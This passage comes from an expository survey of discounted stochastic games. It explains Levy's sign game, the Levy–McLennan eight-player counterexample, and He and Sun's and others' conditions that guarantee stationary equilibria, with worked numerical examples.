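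The sign game therefore has no stationary equilibrium. The argument started from an ε-equilibrium, so it also rules out stationary ε-equilibria. Given any ε below 1/800, one can choose δ between 20ε and 1/40 and then add enough players to make the proof work.

### An equilibrium with one bit of memory

Players who remember the past can avoid this difficulty by counting the minus signs that have passed since the game began and ignoring the rest of the string. The mover plays L if the count is even and R if it is odd.

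To check this, suppose the count is even. If the leading sign is plus, the count stays even and the next mover will play L, so L is worth 1 and R is worth 0.3. If the leading sign is minus, the count becomes odd and the next mover will play R, so L is worth 0.7 and R is worth 0. When the count is odd, R is better by 0.3 in both cases. The later payoffs omitted here are too small to matter, so no one-step deviation is profitable after any history. The profile is therefore subgame perfect, and the players need to remember only whether the count is even or odd.

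In Levy's description of this equilibrium, each player matches or mismatches the previous player's action. This is an equilibrium only if players respond to the action that the previous player was supposed to take. Play continues only after L with a plus sign or R with a minus sign, so players who responded to the actual action would always play L. A player facing a minus sign would then switch to R and get 1 instead of 0.7.

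### Signals, stage numbers and small changes

Adding a public random signal does not give the sign game a stationary equilibrium. Only one player moves at a time, and that player can randomise privately to reproduce any mixture of actions that a signal would produce. If several actions are optimal, so is any mixture of them. A stationary equilibrium with signals would therefore yield one without signals, which the game does not have.

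Letting policies depend on the stage number does not restore existence either. Suppose there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov policies, and let xₘ be the probability that a random state is not pure at stage m. The earlier argument gives xₘ ≤ xₘ₊₁/2. Repeating it k times gives xₘ ≤ 1/2ᵏ for every k, so xₘ = 0, and the same contradiction follows.

There is, however, a Markov equilibrium that isn't subgame perfect. At stage 1, the mover ends the game by playing R when the sign is plus and L when it is minus. At stage 2, the mover would play R in every state, so nobody gains by letting play continue. Play never reaches stage 2, so nobody has to carry out this plan, as with the shop's threat of a price war. If the game is changed so that play continues with some small probability whatever the mover does, stage 2 can be reached. Levy shows that the changed game has no Markov equilibrium,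 subgame perfect or not.

Small enough changes to the game also leave it without a stationary equilibrium. If the payoffs, transition probabilities and discount factor change little enough, the payoffs from every policy profile change by at most ε. A stationary ε-equilibrium of the altered game would then be a stationary 3ε-equilibrium of the original, which cannot exist if ε is small enough.

But the result depends on what counts as a small change to the transitions. Levy measures the change by the largest difference in the probability of any set of next states. By that measure, replacing a deterministic next state with a random one very close to it is as large a change as possible. Suppose that after every transition, a new coin toss determines each sign beyond the hundredth. Only finitely many signs in the current state can then affect what happens, so the game is equivalent to a finite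 one and has a stationary equilibrium by Fink's theorem. An economist who believes that every stock or price is subject to some continuous noise can therefore disregard the sign game. For deterministic models, no general theorem guarantees a stationary equilibrium, even an approximate one.

### Approximate equilibrium on average

An ε-equilibrium has to hold from every starting state, but the sign game has good stationary policies if players care only about their average payoff over random starting states.

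One such policy uses long runs of plus signs as markers. If the string begins with ten plus signs, the mover plays L. Otherwise the mover finds the first run of ten plus signs, counts the minus signs before it, and plays L if the count is even and R if it is odd. This rule is measurable, and almost every string contains such a run. The mover's action is optimal except possibly when the string begins with ten plus signs, which has probability 1/1,024. In that case the next mover may play R, and the current mover then loses 0.3 by playing L. If a fair coin determines each sign of the starting state and β = 0.8, no player can gain more than 0.0015 on average by deviating.

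Simon and Tomkowicz (2017), in *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria*, call sets of states like these "a kind of firewall", because foolish behaviour in a few places absorbs the difficulty caused by measurability. They study Bayesian games, which are one-shot games where players have private information about the state of the world. Robert Simon showed in 2003 that such a game with three players may have no measurable equilibrium. Levy credits Simon's techniques as an inspiration for the sign game.

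Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, soon turned the sign game back into a Bayesian game, with two players, Even and Odd. Each state consists of a string and a whole number that increases by 1 whenever a sign disappears. The payoffs are still 1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0, but Even receives them only in even-numbered states and Odd only in odd-numbered ones. In an even-numbered state, Even acts as the mover and Odd as the next mover. Odd can't tell this state from the one that follows it, where Odd is the mover, and so has to take the same action in both. Likewise, Even can't tell an odd-numbered state from the one that follows it. The players therefore have to solve the sign game in a single stage.

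In Hellman's game, whatever measurable policies the players use, some player will, given some information, be able to gain more than a small amount by deviating. The game does have an equilibrium, found by solving each countable family of connected states separately, but its policies are not measurable. The published version, *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (2014), uses this game to build another that has no equilibrium even in nonmeasurable policies.

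Hellman and Levy's *Equilibria Existence in Bayesian Games* discusses a condition called smoothness under which Bayesian games do have equilibria. Roughly, smoothness requires a measurable way to pick one representative state from each family. Players in the sign game could count minus signs relative to such a representative, but the zero-one law implies that no measurable choice of representatives exists.

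Firewalls still give approximate equilibria on average in Hellman's game, but Simon and Tomkowicz construct a three-player game that has no such equilibrium for any ε up to 1/1000. The right action in a state depends on the actions in two other states, rather than one as in the sign game, and each of those depends on two more. The number of states that matter doubles at every step, so rare firewalls no longer stop errors from spreading. Levy (2020), in *On games without approximate equilibria*, points out that this game also settles whether one-shot games with infinitely many strategies must have approximate equilibria. They may have none even if payoffs are bounded and vary continuously with each player's strategy when the others' strategies are fixed.

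### The error in the second example

The sign game has no bearing on games with absolutely continuous transitions. A counterexample to the existence of stationary equilibria in those games must have simultaneous moves. When only one player moves at a time, the equilibrium payoffs of each auxiliary game form a convex set, so the fixed point used to prove the public-signal theorem gives a stationary equilibrium without signals.

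Levy planned to build a game with no stationary equilibrium around two players, C and D, whose actions affect only the chance that play continues. The other players' behaviour would make C's current payoff negative whenever C's expected future payoff was positive, and positive whenever it was negative. The same would hold for D. This would drive both players' expected payoffs to zero. But the other players' behaviour would also ensure that C's and D's current payoffs were never both zero, which would rule out a stationary equilibrium.

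To achieve this, Levy used a one-shot game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had published in 1986:

| | B picks L | B picks M | B picks R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks L | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| A picks M | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| A picks R | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six pure equilibria: (L, L), (L, R), (M, R), (M, M), (R, M) and (R, L). Each differs from the next in only one player's action, as does the last from the first. Any mixture of two neighbours is also an equilibrium, and there are no others, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

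C's and D's payoffs depended on where A and B were on this loop. As A and B went round it, the pair of payoffs went round the edge of a square centred on (0, 0). C's and D's actions slightly altered A's and B's payoffs, which was supposed to move A and B to the side of the loop where C's and D's payoffs had the required signs.

McLennan noticed that one of the altered games has equilibria that Levy had missed. Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium”*, list them all. For example, if the alteration has size 0.01, then in one equilibrium B plays L, and A plays R with probability 0.995 and L otherwise. A is indifferent between L and R because B plays L, and A's mixture makes B indifferent between L and M. This equilibrium gives C about −0.99, but the proof required a payoff close to 1.

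A different choice of alterations would not have helped. McLennan proved that if each point of the loop is assigned an altered game that varies continuously along the loop, and the alterations are small enough, then some point's altered game has an equilibrium at or near that point. The plan required every equilibrium of each point's altered game to be far from that point. The theorem also applies to other base games, and it rules out every game that meets the conditions Levy had set out.

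### Eight players and a jagged path

The replacement keeps the main idea but not the loop. Levy and McLennan's draft of July 2014 still used the Kohlberg–Mertens game, though its circular set of equilibria no longer seemed to matter. The published version has a simpler base game for A and B:

| | B picks Left | B picks Middle | B picks Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks Up | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
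| A picks Down | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The equilibria form a chain with two ends. It runs from (Up, Left) to (Up, Middle), (Down, Middle) and (Down, Right), and includes the mixtures of neighbours. Each equilibrium also determines a pair of scores for C and D:

| | Up, Left | Up, Middle | Down, Middle | Down, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's score | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| D's score | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

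The scores from the pure equilibria are the four corners of a square, and those from the mixtures form three of its sides. So no equilibrium has scores near (0, 0), although an average of several equilibria can. A slight change in A's and B's payoffs can make any of the four pure equilibria the only equilibrium. To make (Up, Left) the only one, it is enough to raise A's payoff from Up and B's payoff from Left and to lower B's payoff from Right.

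The score for D lets the chain go around (0, 0). With a score for C alone, a chain from −1 to 1 would have to pass through 0. Levy and McLennan note that an equilibrium with a score of 0 would then be unavoidable.

The states are the numbers t from 0 to 1, and state 1 is permanent and pays nothing. There are eight players:

- A and B play one of the four altered versions of the base game.
- E and F each choose 1 or −1, and their choices (e, f) determine the version. Its only equilibrium gives C the score e and D the score f.
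- C and C′ each choose 0 or 1. C receives minus C's score, plus 1/16 if the two choices differ and minus 1/16 if they match. C′ receives the exact opposite of C's payoff.
- D and D′ do the same with D's score.

In state t, all stage payoffs are multiplied by 1 − t. If h of the four players C, C′, D and D′ choose 1, play continues with probability (1 − t)h/64 to a state uniformly distributed between t and 1. Otherwise play moves to state 1. The state therefore never decreases. Play continues with probability at most 1/16, so it reaches state 1 after fewer than 1.07 stages on average. The transitions are absolutely continuous with respect to a measure that gives state 1 probability 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly over the interval.

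### How expectations affect payoffs

Suppose there is a stationary equilibrium. Let ω_C be C's discounted expected payoff from the next stage on if play continues from state t. If ω_C is positive, C gains slightly from making continuation more likely, and C′, whose payoffs are the opposite, loses. C and C′ are also playing a game of matching and mismatching, so each has to randomise to keep the other indifferent. The calculation gives both the same probability of choosing 1:

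1/2 + ω_C/16.

C's behaviour therefore reveals whether C's prospects are good or bad, and D's behaviour does the same for D.

Let c be 1 if C chooses 1 and −1 if C chooses 0, and define d in the same way for D. E's payoff is e(c + ρd) and F's is f(d − ρc), where ρ depends on the state and lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The averages of c and d are ω_C/8 and ω_D/8. If ρ were 0, E would choose the sign of ω_C and F would choose the sign of ω_D.

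A and B then play the version in which these signs are C's and D's scores, and C and D receive payoffs of roughly the opposite signs. So C loses today if C expects to gain from continuing, and vice versa.

### The contradiction at state 1

Let V_C(t) and V_D(t) be the continuation values of C and D in state t, and let

W_C(t) = ∫ V_C(s) ds and W_D(t) = ∫ V_D(s) ds,

where both integrals run from t to 1. Since the next state is uniform on this interval, W_C has the same sign as C's prospects and W_D has the same sign as D's. Define

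J(t) = ½ W_C(t)² + ½ W_D(t)².

As t increases, the interval of integration loses its left end, so W_C changes at the rate −V_C and W_D at the rate −V_D. J therefore changes at the rate

J′ = −W_C V_C − W_D V_D.

Play rarely continues, so today's payoffs make up most of V_C and V_D. Today's payoffs have the opposite signs to W_C and W_D, so J′ is positive and J must rise from state 0 to state 1. At state 1 both integrals cover an interval of length zero, so J(1) = 0. J(0) would then have to be negative, which is impossible because J is never negative.

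This argument works wherever E and F have a strict preference between their actions. If one of them is indifferent and randomises, A and B play a mixture of the altered games, and C's and D's payoffs may have the wrong signs. If ρ were zero, this could happen throughout a range of states where W_D is zero, so the construction includes ρ to prevent it.

E is indifferent only if W_C = −ρW_D, and F only if W_D = ρW_C. In either case, ρ equals a ratio of W_C and W_D, up to sign. W_C and W_D are integrals of bounded functions, so they are differentiable at almost every state, and so is their ratio at almost every state where it is defined. Levy and McLennan therefore let ρ follow a path of Brownian motion, the standard model of a particle's random movement, scaled to stay between −1/2 and 1/2. Such a path is continuous but so jagged that, with probability one, it agrees with any function that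 is differentiable almost everywhere only on a set of states of probability zero. This requires the path to lack even an approximate derivative, which is a derivative taken after ignoring a vanishing share of the nearby points. Lacking an ordinary derivative everywhere is not enough.

The set of states where W_C and W_D are both zero must also be negligible, because C's and D's current payoffs are never both close to zero. E and F therefore have strict preferences in almost every state.

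A nonzero ρ can still make E choose the wrong sign for C, but only if |W_C| is less than half of |W_D|. In that case, D's term in J′ is at least (13/16)(1 − t)|W_D|, while C's term can subtract at most (19/32)(1 − t)|W_D|. Since 13/16 = 26/32 is greater than 19/32, J still rises. The same argument works with C and D exchanged, and the contradiction holds for every positive discount factor.

### Equilibria that the eight-player game does have

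The absolutely continuous transitions guarantee stationary ε-equilibria for every ε > 0 and a stationary equilibrium with a public signal. In the equilibrium with a signal, everyone sees the result of a coin toss before each stage. E and F both choose 1 on heads and −1 on tails, A and B play the only equilibrium of the resulting version, and the other four players choose 0 or 1 with equal probability. C and D then lose about 1 on heads and gain about 1 on tails, so their expected future payoffs are always exactly zero. This makes E and F indifferent, so they have no reason to deviate from following the coin.

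The players don't need a coin if they know the stage number. Suppose E and F both choose 1 at odd stages and −1 at even stages. C and D then lose at odd stages and gain at even ones. At an odd stage, C and D have good prospects because they gain at the next stage, so E and F want to choose 1. At an even stage, C and D have bad prospects, so E and F want to choose −1. With matching behaviour by the other players, this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov policies. The eight-player game therefore has a Markov perfect equilibrium but no stationary one. As in the three-player quitting game, each player has a reason to use the stage number only because the others use it.

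In 2013, Levy wrote that it was unknown whether every game with absolutely continuous transitions has a Markov perfect equilibrium of this broader kind. The sign game shows that games with deterministic transitions need not have one.

It was also unknown whether a counterexample with absolutely continuous transitions could remain one after small changes to the game, as the sign game does. The proof for the eight-player game depends on the fine detail of ρ. A smooth function can be arbitrarily close to a Brownian path, and the proof fails if such a function replaces ρ.

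*On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) considers players who care only about their expected payoff from a random starting state, which equals 1 with probability 1/2 and is otherwise uniform. The game has no stationary equilibrium under this weaker requirement either, because the players could extend any such equilibrium to one that holds from every state.

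The game depends on the next state having a different distribution for every current state. From state t, the next state is uniform between t and 1, so the lower end of the interval identifies the current state exactly. This violates the condition under which He and Sun prove that a stationary equilibrium exists.

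## Conditions that guarantee a stationary equilibrium with uncountably many states

The eight-player game shows that absolutely continuous transitions do not guarantee a stationary equilibrium, even with finitely many actions. Some existence theorems restrict the transitions further and allow almost any payoffs. Others also restrict the payoffs, for example by requiring that each player's effort makes the others' effort more worthwhile.

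The proofs of the theorems that restrict only transitions start from the same fixed point as the public-signal theorem. This is a function v such that, for every state s, v(s) lies in the convex hull of P_v(s), the set of equilibrium payoffs of the auxiliary game. A stationary equilibrium requires v(s) to lie in P_v(s) itself. The proofs therefore replace v with a function v* whose value in every state s lies in P_v(s), without changing any player's expected continuation value after any action. The auxiliary games then stay the same, so the policies that yield v* pass the one-step deviation test.

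### A few fixed distributions

In 1989, T. Parthasarathy and S. Sinha proved that a stationary equilibrium exists if each player has finitely many actions and the distribution of the next state depends only on the joint action, not on the current state. The distributions must also be atomless, meaning that no single state has positive probability.

With two players and two actions each, the next state can have only four distributions, so v gives each player four expected continuation values. By Lyapunov's theorem, there is a v* that gives the same eight values. This v* works from every state, so players don't have to remember the previous state, unlike in Jaskiewicz and Nowak's theorem, where the distributions changed with it.

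Under this condition, the state cannot persist. For given catches, a large fish stock today would make a large stock tomorrow no more likely than a small stock today would.

Nowak relaxed this in 2003. The next state now has the distribution

w₁(s, a) μ₁ + … + w_J(s, a) μ_J,

where the distributions μⱼ are fixed and atomless. The weights can depend on the current state and, continuously, on the actions. Nowak also allows a countable set of special states with positive probability, and players may have infinitely many actions. A good state can now persist, because it can put more weight on a favourable distribution.

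An example adapted from a 2007 paper of Nowak's shows how much this simplifies a game. Two players choose efforts a₁ and a₂ between 0 and 1. The state x, also between 0 and 1, measures how much their efforts reinforce each other, and player i's stage payoff is

a₁ + a₂ + 2x a₁a₂ − 2aᵢ².

The next state x′ is drawn from the density 2x′ with probability (x + a₁ + a₂)/3 and from the density 2 − 2x′ otherwise. More effort today therefore makes a high state more likely tomorrow.

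Let M be the difference between the expected continuation values under the two densities. One more unit of effort raises the probability of the better density by 1/3, so it adds k = βM/3 to a player's future payoff. Setting the derivative of the total payoff to zero gives the symmetric policy

a(x) = (1 + k)/(4 − 2x).

The continuation values of all the states affect behaviour only through the number k. Putting this policy back into the evaluation recursion gives

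k(3/β − 1/3) = (ln 2 − 1/2)(1 + k)².

At β = 0.8, the relevant solution is k ≈ 0.064 (the other would require efforts above 1). Equilibrium effort rises from 0.27 in state 0 to 0.53 in state 1. In every state it is 6.4% higher than if players cared only about the current stage.

### Noise as part of the state

In many economic models, the state has a lasting part h, such as a firm's capital, and a random part r, such as this season's demand. In *Noisy Stochastic Games*, Duggan (2012) proves that a stationary equilibrium exists if r is atomless and the previous state and actions affect it only through the current h. They may affect h in any way that meets the usual conditions, and r may also affect payoffs.

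To calculate an expected continuation value, a player can average over r′ for each h′ and then over h′, so v* only has to match the average of v over the noise. In the earlier game with actions A and B, for example, noise r that is uniform between 0 and 1 can replace the public signal if the players pick A when r is at most 1/2 and B otherwise.

The same trick gives the eight-player game a stationary equilibrium if its state also includes a number r that is redrawn uniformly at each stage and affects neither payoffs nor transitions. The players can then use r as their coin. But r is not payoff-relevant in Maskin and Tirole's sense, so this result only restates the public-signal theorem.

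Duggan's theorem is more informative when the noise affects payoffs. Suppose that picking A together pays 2r instead of 1. A public coin that chose A half the time would give each player an expected payoff of r in a state with noise r, which averages 1/2 over all r. Without a coin, the players can pick A only when r is above 0.707. Their payoffs then differ from those with the coin in almost every state, but still average 1/2 over all r.

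In this equilibrium, each player gets 0 at r = 0.70 and 1.42 at r = 0.71, although the two payoff tables are nearly identical. The policies are Markov, but they violate the principle that minor causes should have minor effects.

### He and Sun's condition

He and Sun found a condition that covers all these cases. It concerns how much of the next state the transition densities depend on.

Let 𝒢 be a partial description of the state, such as one that reports h but not r. Formally, 𝒢 is a σ-algebra, the collection of all events that someone who knows only the partial description can confirm or rule out. Let z(s′ | s, a) be the density of the next state with respect to a fixed probability measure μ. A game has a coarser transition kernel if some 𝒢 satisfies two conditions:

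- For every current state s and joint action a, the density z(s′ | s, a) depends on s′ only through its partial description. In symbols, z(· | s, a) is 𝒢-measurable.
- There is no 𝒢-atom, which is an event D of positive probability within which the partial description reveals the whole state. In symbols, D is a 𝒢-atom if, for every measurable set E inside D, some E₁ in 𝒢 makes E and E₁ ∩ D differ only by a set of probability zero.

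If 𝒢 reports h and r is atomless noise, knowing h never reveals r, so there is no 𝒢-atom.

The more general version is a decomposable coarser transition kernel. The density may now be a finite sum

z(s′ | s, a) = z₁(s′, s, a) ρ₁(s′) + … + z_J(s′, s, a) ρ_J(s′),

where all the functions are nonnegative. Each zⱼ depends on s′ only through the partial description. Each ρⱼ may depend on every detail of s′, but not on the current state or the actions. Among next states with the same partial description, the density can therefore have only J basic shapes and combinations of them.

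He and Sun prove that every discounted game with such a kernel has a stationary equilibrium. They assume that action sets are compact, payoffs are bounded and continuous in the actions, and transitions are norm-continuous in the actions.

### Why averaging is enough

Write E[v | 𝒢](s′) for the average of v over all states with the same partial description as s′. If the density depends only on that description, then

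∫ v(s′) z(s′ | s, a) μ(ds′) = ∫ E[v | 𝒢](s′) z(s′ | s, a) μ(ds′).

Expected continuation values therefore depend on v only through these averages.

Suppose that each state has a closed set of available values, that these sets have a suitable common bound, and that they vary measurably with the state. E. B. Dynkin and I. V. Evstigneev proved in the 1970s that, if there is no 𝒢-atom, picking values from the sets themselves can produce any averages that picking from their convex hulls can.

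The public-signal argument gives a v with v(s) in the convex hull of P_v(s). The theorem of Dynkin and Evstigneev then gives a v* with v*(s) in P_v(s) and the same averages as v. Because the averages are the same, v and v* produce identical auxiliary games, so P_v(s) = P_v*(s). Hence v*(s) is an equilibrium payoff of the auxiliary game at s built from v* itself, and a measurable choice of equilibrium policies completes the proof.

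For a decomposable kernel, v* must also reproduce the averages of vρ₁, …, vρ_J. He and Sun get this by applying the same theorem to the list (v, vρ₁, …, vρ_J) instead of to v alone.

The earlier results correspond to different choices of 𝒢:

| Result | What the partial description reports | Terms in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Public signal | The original state, but not the signal | One |
| Duggan's noisy games | h, but not the noise r | One |
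| State-independent transitions | Nothing | One for each joint action |
| Nowak's mixtures | Nothing | One for each fixed distribution |

A state with positive probability is always a 𝒢-atom, so an extension is needed to cover Nowak's special states. Wei He and Yeneng Sun require a decomposable kernel only on the rest of the state space. In the countably many special states, their fixed-point map tracks policies as well as values, much like the maps of 1964.

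### A density that depends on every detail

In an example of He and Sun's, the state is a point (h, r) of the unit square, and the density of the next state (h′, r′) is

h′(h′ + h)/(2/3 + h) + r′(2h′ + r)/(1 + r).

Each term integrates to 1/2. For simplicity, actions do not affect the transitions, although they may affect payoffs in any way.

The densities at (h′, r′) from all current states together determine both h′ and r′, so no coarser description of the next state is sufficient and the simple form of the condition fails. He and Sun's proof uses only the current states (0, 0) and (1/3, 0). These are not quite enough, because the next states (1/6, 1) and (1/2, 0) have the same density from both. Adding the current state (0, 1) removes all such ambiguities.

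The decomposable form does hold. Let 𝒢 contain only the information in h′, and take ρ₁ = h′ and ρ₂ = r′. Their coefficients, (h′ + h)/(2/3 + h) and (2h′ + r)/(1 + r), do not involve r′. For a fixed h′, the density is therefore affine in r′, whatever the current state.

To see what this requires of the players, suppose that v is 1/2 everywhere but only 0 and 1 are equilibrium payoffs. Choosing the equilibrium worth 1 when r′ is at most 1/2 gives the right plain average. But the transitions favour high values of r′, so the expected continuation value is only 3/8. For each h′, the players have to match two integrals over r′:

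∫ v* dr′ = 1/2 and ∫ r′v* dr′ = 1/4.

Choosing the equilibrium worth 1 when r′ lies between 1/4 and 3/4 satisfies both. The expected continuation value is then 1/2 from every current state.

### Prices and demand shocks

He and Sun use the decomposable form to study shocks whose distribution depends on what happened in the previous stage. Their main application extends Maskin and Tirole's 1988 model in which two firms take turns setting prices.

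In the new version, either firm or both may be active at a given stage. An active firm chooses a price from a finite list, since it cannot charge fractions of a penny, and an inactive firm keeps its previous price. The firm with the lower price serves the whole market, and the firms split the market if their prices are equal. The state records which firms are active, the previous prices and a demand shock r, which affects sales and costs.

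The prices and the state determine how likely each set of firms is to be active next. The distribution of the next shock may depend on the last two sets of prices and on which firms are and were active. For instance, customers may buy less just after a price rise than if the same price had been in force for longer. Duggan's theorem does not cover this case because the previous stage directly affects the shock.

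The condition holds with a partial description that includes everything except the shock. Suppose there are 100 possible prices. Given which firms are now active and the latest prices, the shock's distribution can vary only with the earlier activity (three possibilities) and the earlier pair of prices (10,000 possibilities). So there are at most 30,000 distributions, and v* can match averages under all of them at once, as long as the shocks are atomless. The duopoly therefore has a stationary equilibrium, although the theorem doesn't determine what prices the firms charge.

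One could instead add the earlier prices and activity to the state and apply Duggan's theorem, but He and Sun point out that the resulting policies might depend on this extra information. Such policies would not be Markov in the original game, because the information has no further effect on payoffs once the firms have seen the shock.

They suggest a further version in which firms decide whether to enter or leave the market and how much capital to hold. A large firm's exit could then shift the distribution of demand more than a small firm's would.

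### How tight the condition is

Both parts of the condition are necessary for the averaging step. Suppose D is a 𝒢-atom and the available values are 0 and 1 inside D and 0 elsewhere. The convex hulls allow a function equal to 1/2 throughout D. But within D the partial description determines the state, so averaging over states with the same description leaves a function with values 0 and 1 unchanged and can't produce 1/2.

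The sum must also be finite. He and Sun construct a kernel with infinitely many terms, using functions φ₁, φ₂, … that take only the values −1 and 1. Suppose the available values are −1 and 1 and v is 0 everywhere. Then v* must have average 0 and be uncorrelated with every φₙ. They choose the φₙ so that only the zero function meets these requirements, up to a set of probability zero. Since the zero function never takes the values −1 or 1, no suitable v* exists.

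He and Sun conclude that their condition is minimal for proofs that work through the auxiliary games in this way. Because this conclusion is only about the proof method, a game that violates the condition may still have a stationary equilibrium.

The eight-player game violates the condition because the density from state t is zero below t and positive above it. One can therefore identify the next state exactly by comparing the densities from all current states. He and Sun show that the game still violates the condition when the density is split into finitely many terms.

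The fishing model with random weather has the same problem. If the next stock is uniform between 90% and 110% of some level that depends on the remaining fish, the endpoints of these intervals reveal the stock in the same way. Random weather is therefore not enough to guarantee a stationary equilibrium if the state records only the resulting stock. But if the state also includes this season's fish price, drawn afresh each year from an atomless distribution, the model is a noisy game. It then has a stationary equilibrium if payoffs are bounded and a fixed share of the fish always escapes.

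Adding normally distributed noise to a level that varies continuously with a one-dimensional state does not help either, because the resulting densities have infinitely many independent shapes, however one groups the next states. *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* (2026) works with ε-equilibria in a setting of this general kind, relying on Nowak's 1985 existence theorem.

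### Additive payoffs and transitions

Restrictions on payoffs can make the averaging step unnecessary. In an additive game, payoffs and transition probabilities are sums of terms that each depend on the state and only one player's action. This satisfies the separability conditions of Himmelberg and colleagues' 1976 theorem.

The shared-resource game is additive because taking adds 1 to a player's own payoff, subtracts 2 from the other's and lowers the resource's chance of survival by 1/2, whatever the other player does. When Rich is worth 2.5 tomorrow, both players are indifferent between taking and not taking, and each one's payoff ranges from 1 to 4 depending only on how likely the other is to take. The equilibrium payoffs therefore fill the square from (1, 1) to (4, 4), which is convex.

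In every additive game, the set of equilibrium payoffs of each auxiliary game is convex. A player's best actions in an auxiliary game don't depend on what the others do, and the player can use any mixture of them. Each player's choice contributes a list of payoffs, one for each player, and the lists available from these mixtures form a convex set. The set of equilibrium payoffs is the sum of these convex sets. The fixed point in the proof of the public-signal theorem therefore gives a stationary equilibrium without a public signal.

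In 1987, Nowak proved that additive games with absolutely continuous transitions and compact sets of actions have stationary equilibria from every starting state. According to *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021), the same work also gave stationary ε-equilibria without randomisation. ("ARAT" stands for additive rewards and additive transitions.)

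Exact equilibria without randomisation may not exist, even with two states. But Jaskiewicz and Nowak proved in 2015 that two players with finitely many actions can avoid randomising if the transitions are atomless and their policies can depend on the previous state as well as the current one, because variation in the previous state replaces private randomisation.

More recent research adds constraints, such as a limit on each player's expected discounted pollution. A player's best policy may then depend on where the game starts, because the limit applies to the total over the whole game. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* proves that stationary ε-equilibria exist under norm continuity when transitions have densities. The results imply that additive games have exact stationary equilibria.

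None of this relies on He and Sun's condition, and additive games need not satisfy it. But additivity excludes many standard models. For example, a firm's revenue is its quantity times a price that usually depends on its rivals' quantities, and this product doesn't split into separate terms.

### Strategic complementarities

Players' actions are strategic complements if raising one player's action increases the others' gain from raising theirs. In the game of efforts, one more unit of effort by player 2 raises the marginal payoff of player 1's effort by 2x. Under mild conditions, one-shot games with this property have a highest and a lowest equilibrium in pure actions.

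Laurent Curtat used complementarities in 1996 to prove that some stochastic games have stationary equilibria. In these games, states and actions are vectors of numbers in bounded intervals. Payoffs and transitions must vary smoothly, and higher states must encourage higher actions. Payoffs must also satisfy strict diagonal dominance, which means a player's own action affects the marginal payoff of that action more strongly than all the other players' actions together. In the game of efforts, a player's own effect on this marginal payoff is −4 and the other player's is at most 2.

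Diagonal dominance ensures that each relevant auxiliary game has only one equilibrium, so there is no need to take a convex hull. Curtat shows that equilibrium actions and payoffs then increase with the state at a bounded rate. Functions with a common bound on their rate of change can't oscillate faster and faster, as the functions fₖ did. Any sequence of them has a subsequence that converges uniformly, and under uniform convergence the limit of a product is the product of the limits. Juliusz Schauder's fixed-point theorem then gives a stationary equilibrium in pure policies that increase with the state. Rabah Amir obtained a related result in 2002.

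These conditions are demanding. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2014), in *A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities*, note that the conditions exclude payoffs whose slope becomes infinite at zero, which economists often use. Their theorem needs neither smoothness nor diagonal dominance, and equilibrium actions need not increase with the state.

For this existence result, stage payoffs must be bounded, nonnegative and increasing in the other players' actions. The worst state, 0, is permanent, and every player's payoff there is zero. From state s, the next state is either 0 or drawn from one of finitely many distributions λⱼ(· | s). Higher actions make a draw from each λⱼ more likely, and the players' actions must be complements in their effect on both payoffs and these probabilities.

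Under these assumptions, higher continuation values strengthen the incentive to avoid state 0, so the highest and lowest equilibrium actions of every auxiliary game rise. These higher actions by the others raise each player's payoff. Let T(v) be the payoffs from the lowest equilibrium in each state when continuation values are v. Applying T repeatedly from v = 0 produces values that never fall and are bounded above, so they converge in every state. The limit is measurable, expected continuation values also converge, and the limiting policies form a stationary equilibrium. Starting from the largest possible values and always taking the highest equilibrium gives another. Every other stationary equilibrium in pure policies lies between the two.

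One of their examples is a partnership. At each stage, both players see their current returns s₁ and s₂, which lie between 0 and 1, and decide whether to work. The payoffs are:

| | Player 2 works | Player 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 works | s₁, s₂ | s₁ − 0.8, 0.2 |
| Player 1 shirks | 0.2, s₂ − 0.8 | 0, 0 |

The partnership survives with probability (s₁ + s₂)/2 if both work, a quarter of that if one works, and 0 if neither does. If it survives, the new returns are independent and uniform. The discount factor is 0.9.

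W is a player's expected payoff just before the players learn the returns. The lower iteration starts from W = 0, gives 0.22 and then 0.30, and rises to 0.37. The upper iteration starts from W = 10, the value of earning 1 forever, gives 5.0, 2.7 and 1.7, and falls to 0.87. Both players work for 39% of possible returns in the lowest equilibrium and 91% in the highest. The equilibria differ because expectations are self-fulfilling, as a partnership is worth preserving only if the partner will work in future.

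The proof by Balbus and colleagues does not require absolutely continuous transitions, because it uses convergence in every state instead of weak convergence. The distributions λⱼ can put all their probability on a single next state. The sign game also moves to a definite next state or ends, but it lacks complementarity, because a mover who faces a minus sign wants to do the opposite of what the next mover will do.

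The main restriction is the requirement that there be a permanent worst state. In a model of price competition, Balbus and colleagues interpret this state as the loss of all demand. If there is always some chance of reaching it, play eventually gets there and stays.

### Weak interaction and shared resources

Ulrich Horst showed in 2005 that players' actions don't have to be complements if the players affect one another only weakly. His conditions keep equilibrium policies from changing too fast with the state, so Schauder's theorem again gives a stationary equilibrium.

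In the game of efforts, with k held fixed, player 1's best reply is (1 + k + 2x a₂)/4, so a change in player 2's effort moves it by at most half as much. With more players, these effects add up. If each opponent could move a player's best reply by 0.3 per unit, keeping the total effect below 1 would allow at most three opponents. Players also affect one another through future payoffs. Horst's conditions can therefore limit the number of players or require a sufficiently low discount factor, whereas the complementarity theorems do neither.

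Resource games need separate arguments because one player's catch usually makes restraint less worthwhile for the others. Prajit Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram proved in 1992 that such a game has a stationary equilibrium in pure policies if all players have the same strictly concave payoff from their own catch and leaving more of the resource makes larger future stocks more likely. Their theorem covers deterministic growth. Extending it to players with different payoffs is difficult, and the known results for that case rely on special transition probabilities.

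### Existence conditions compared

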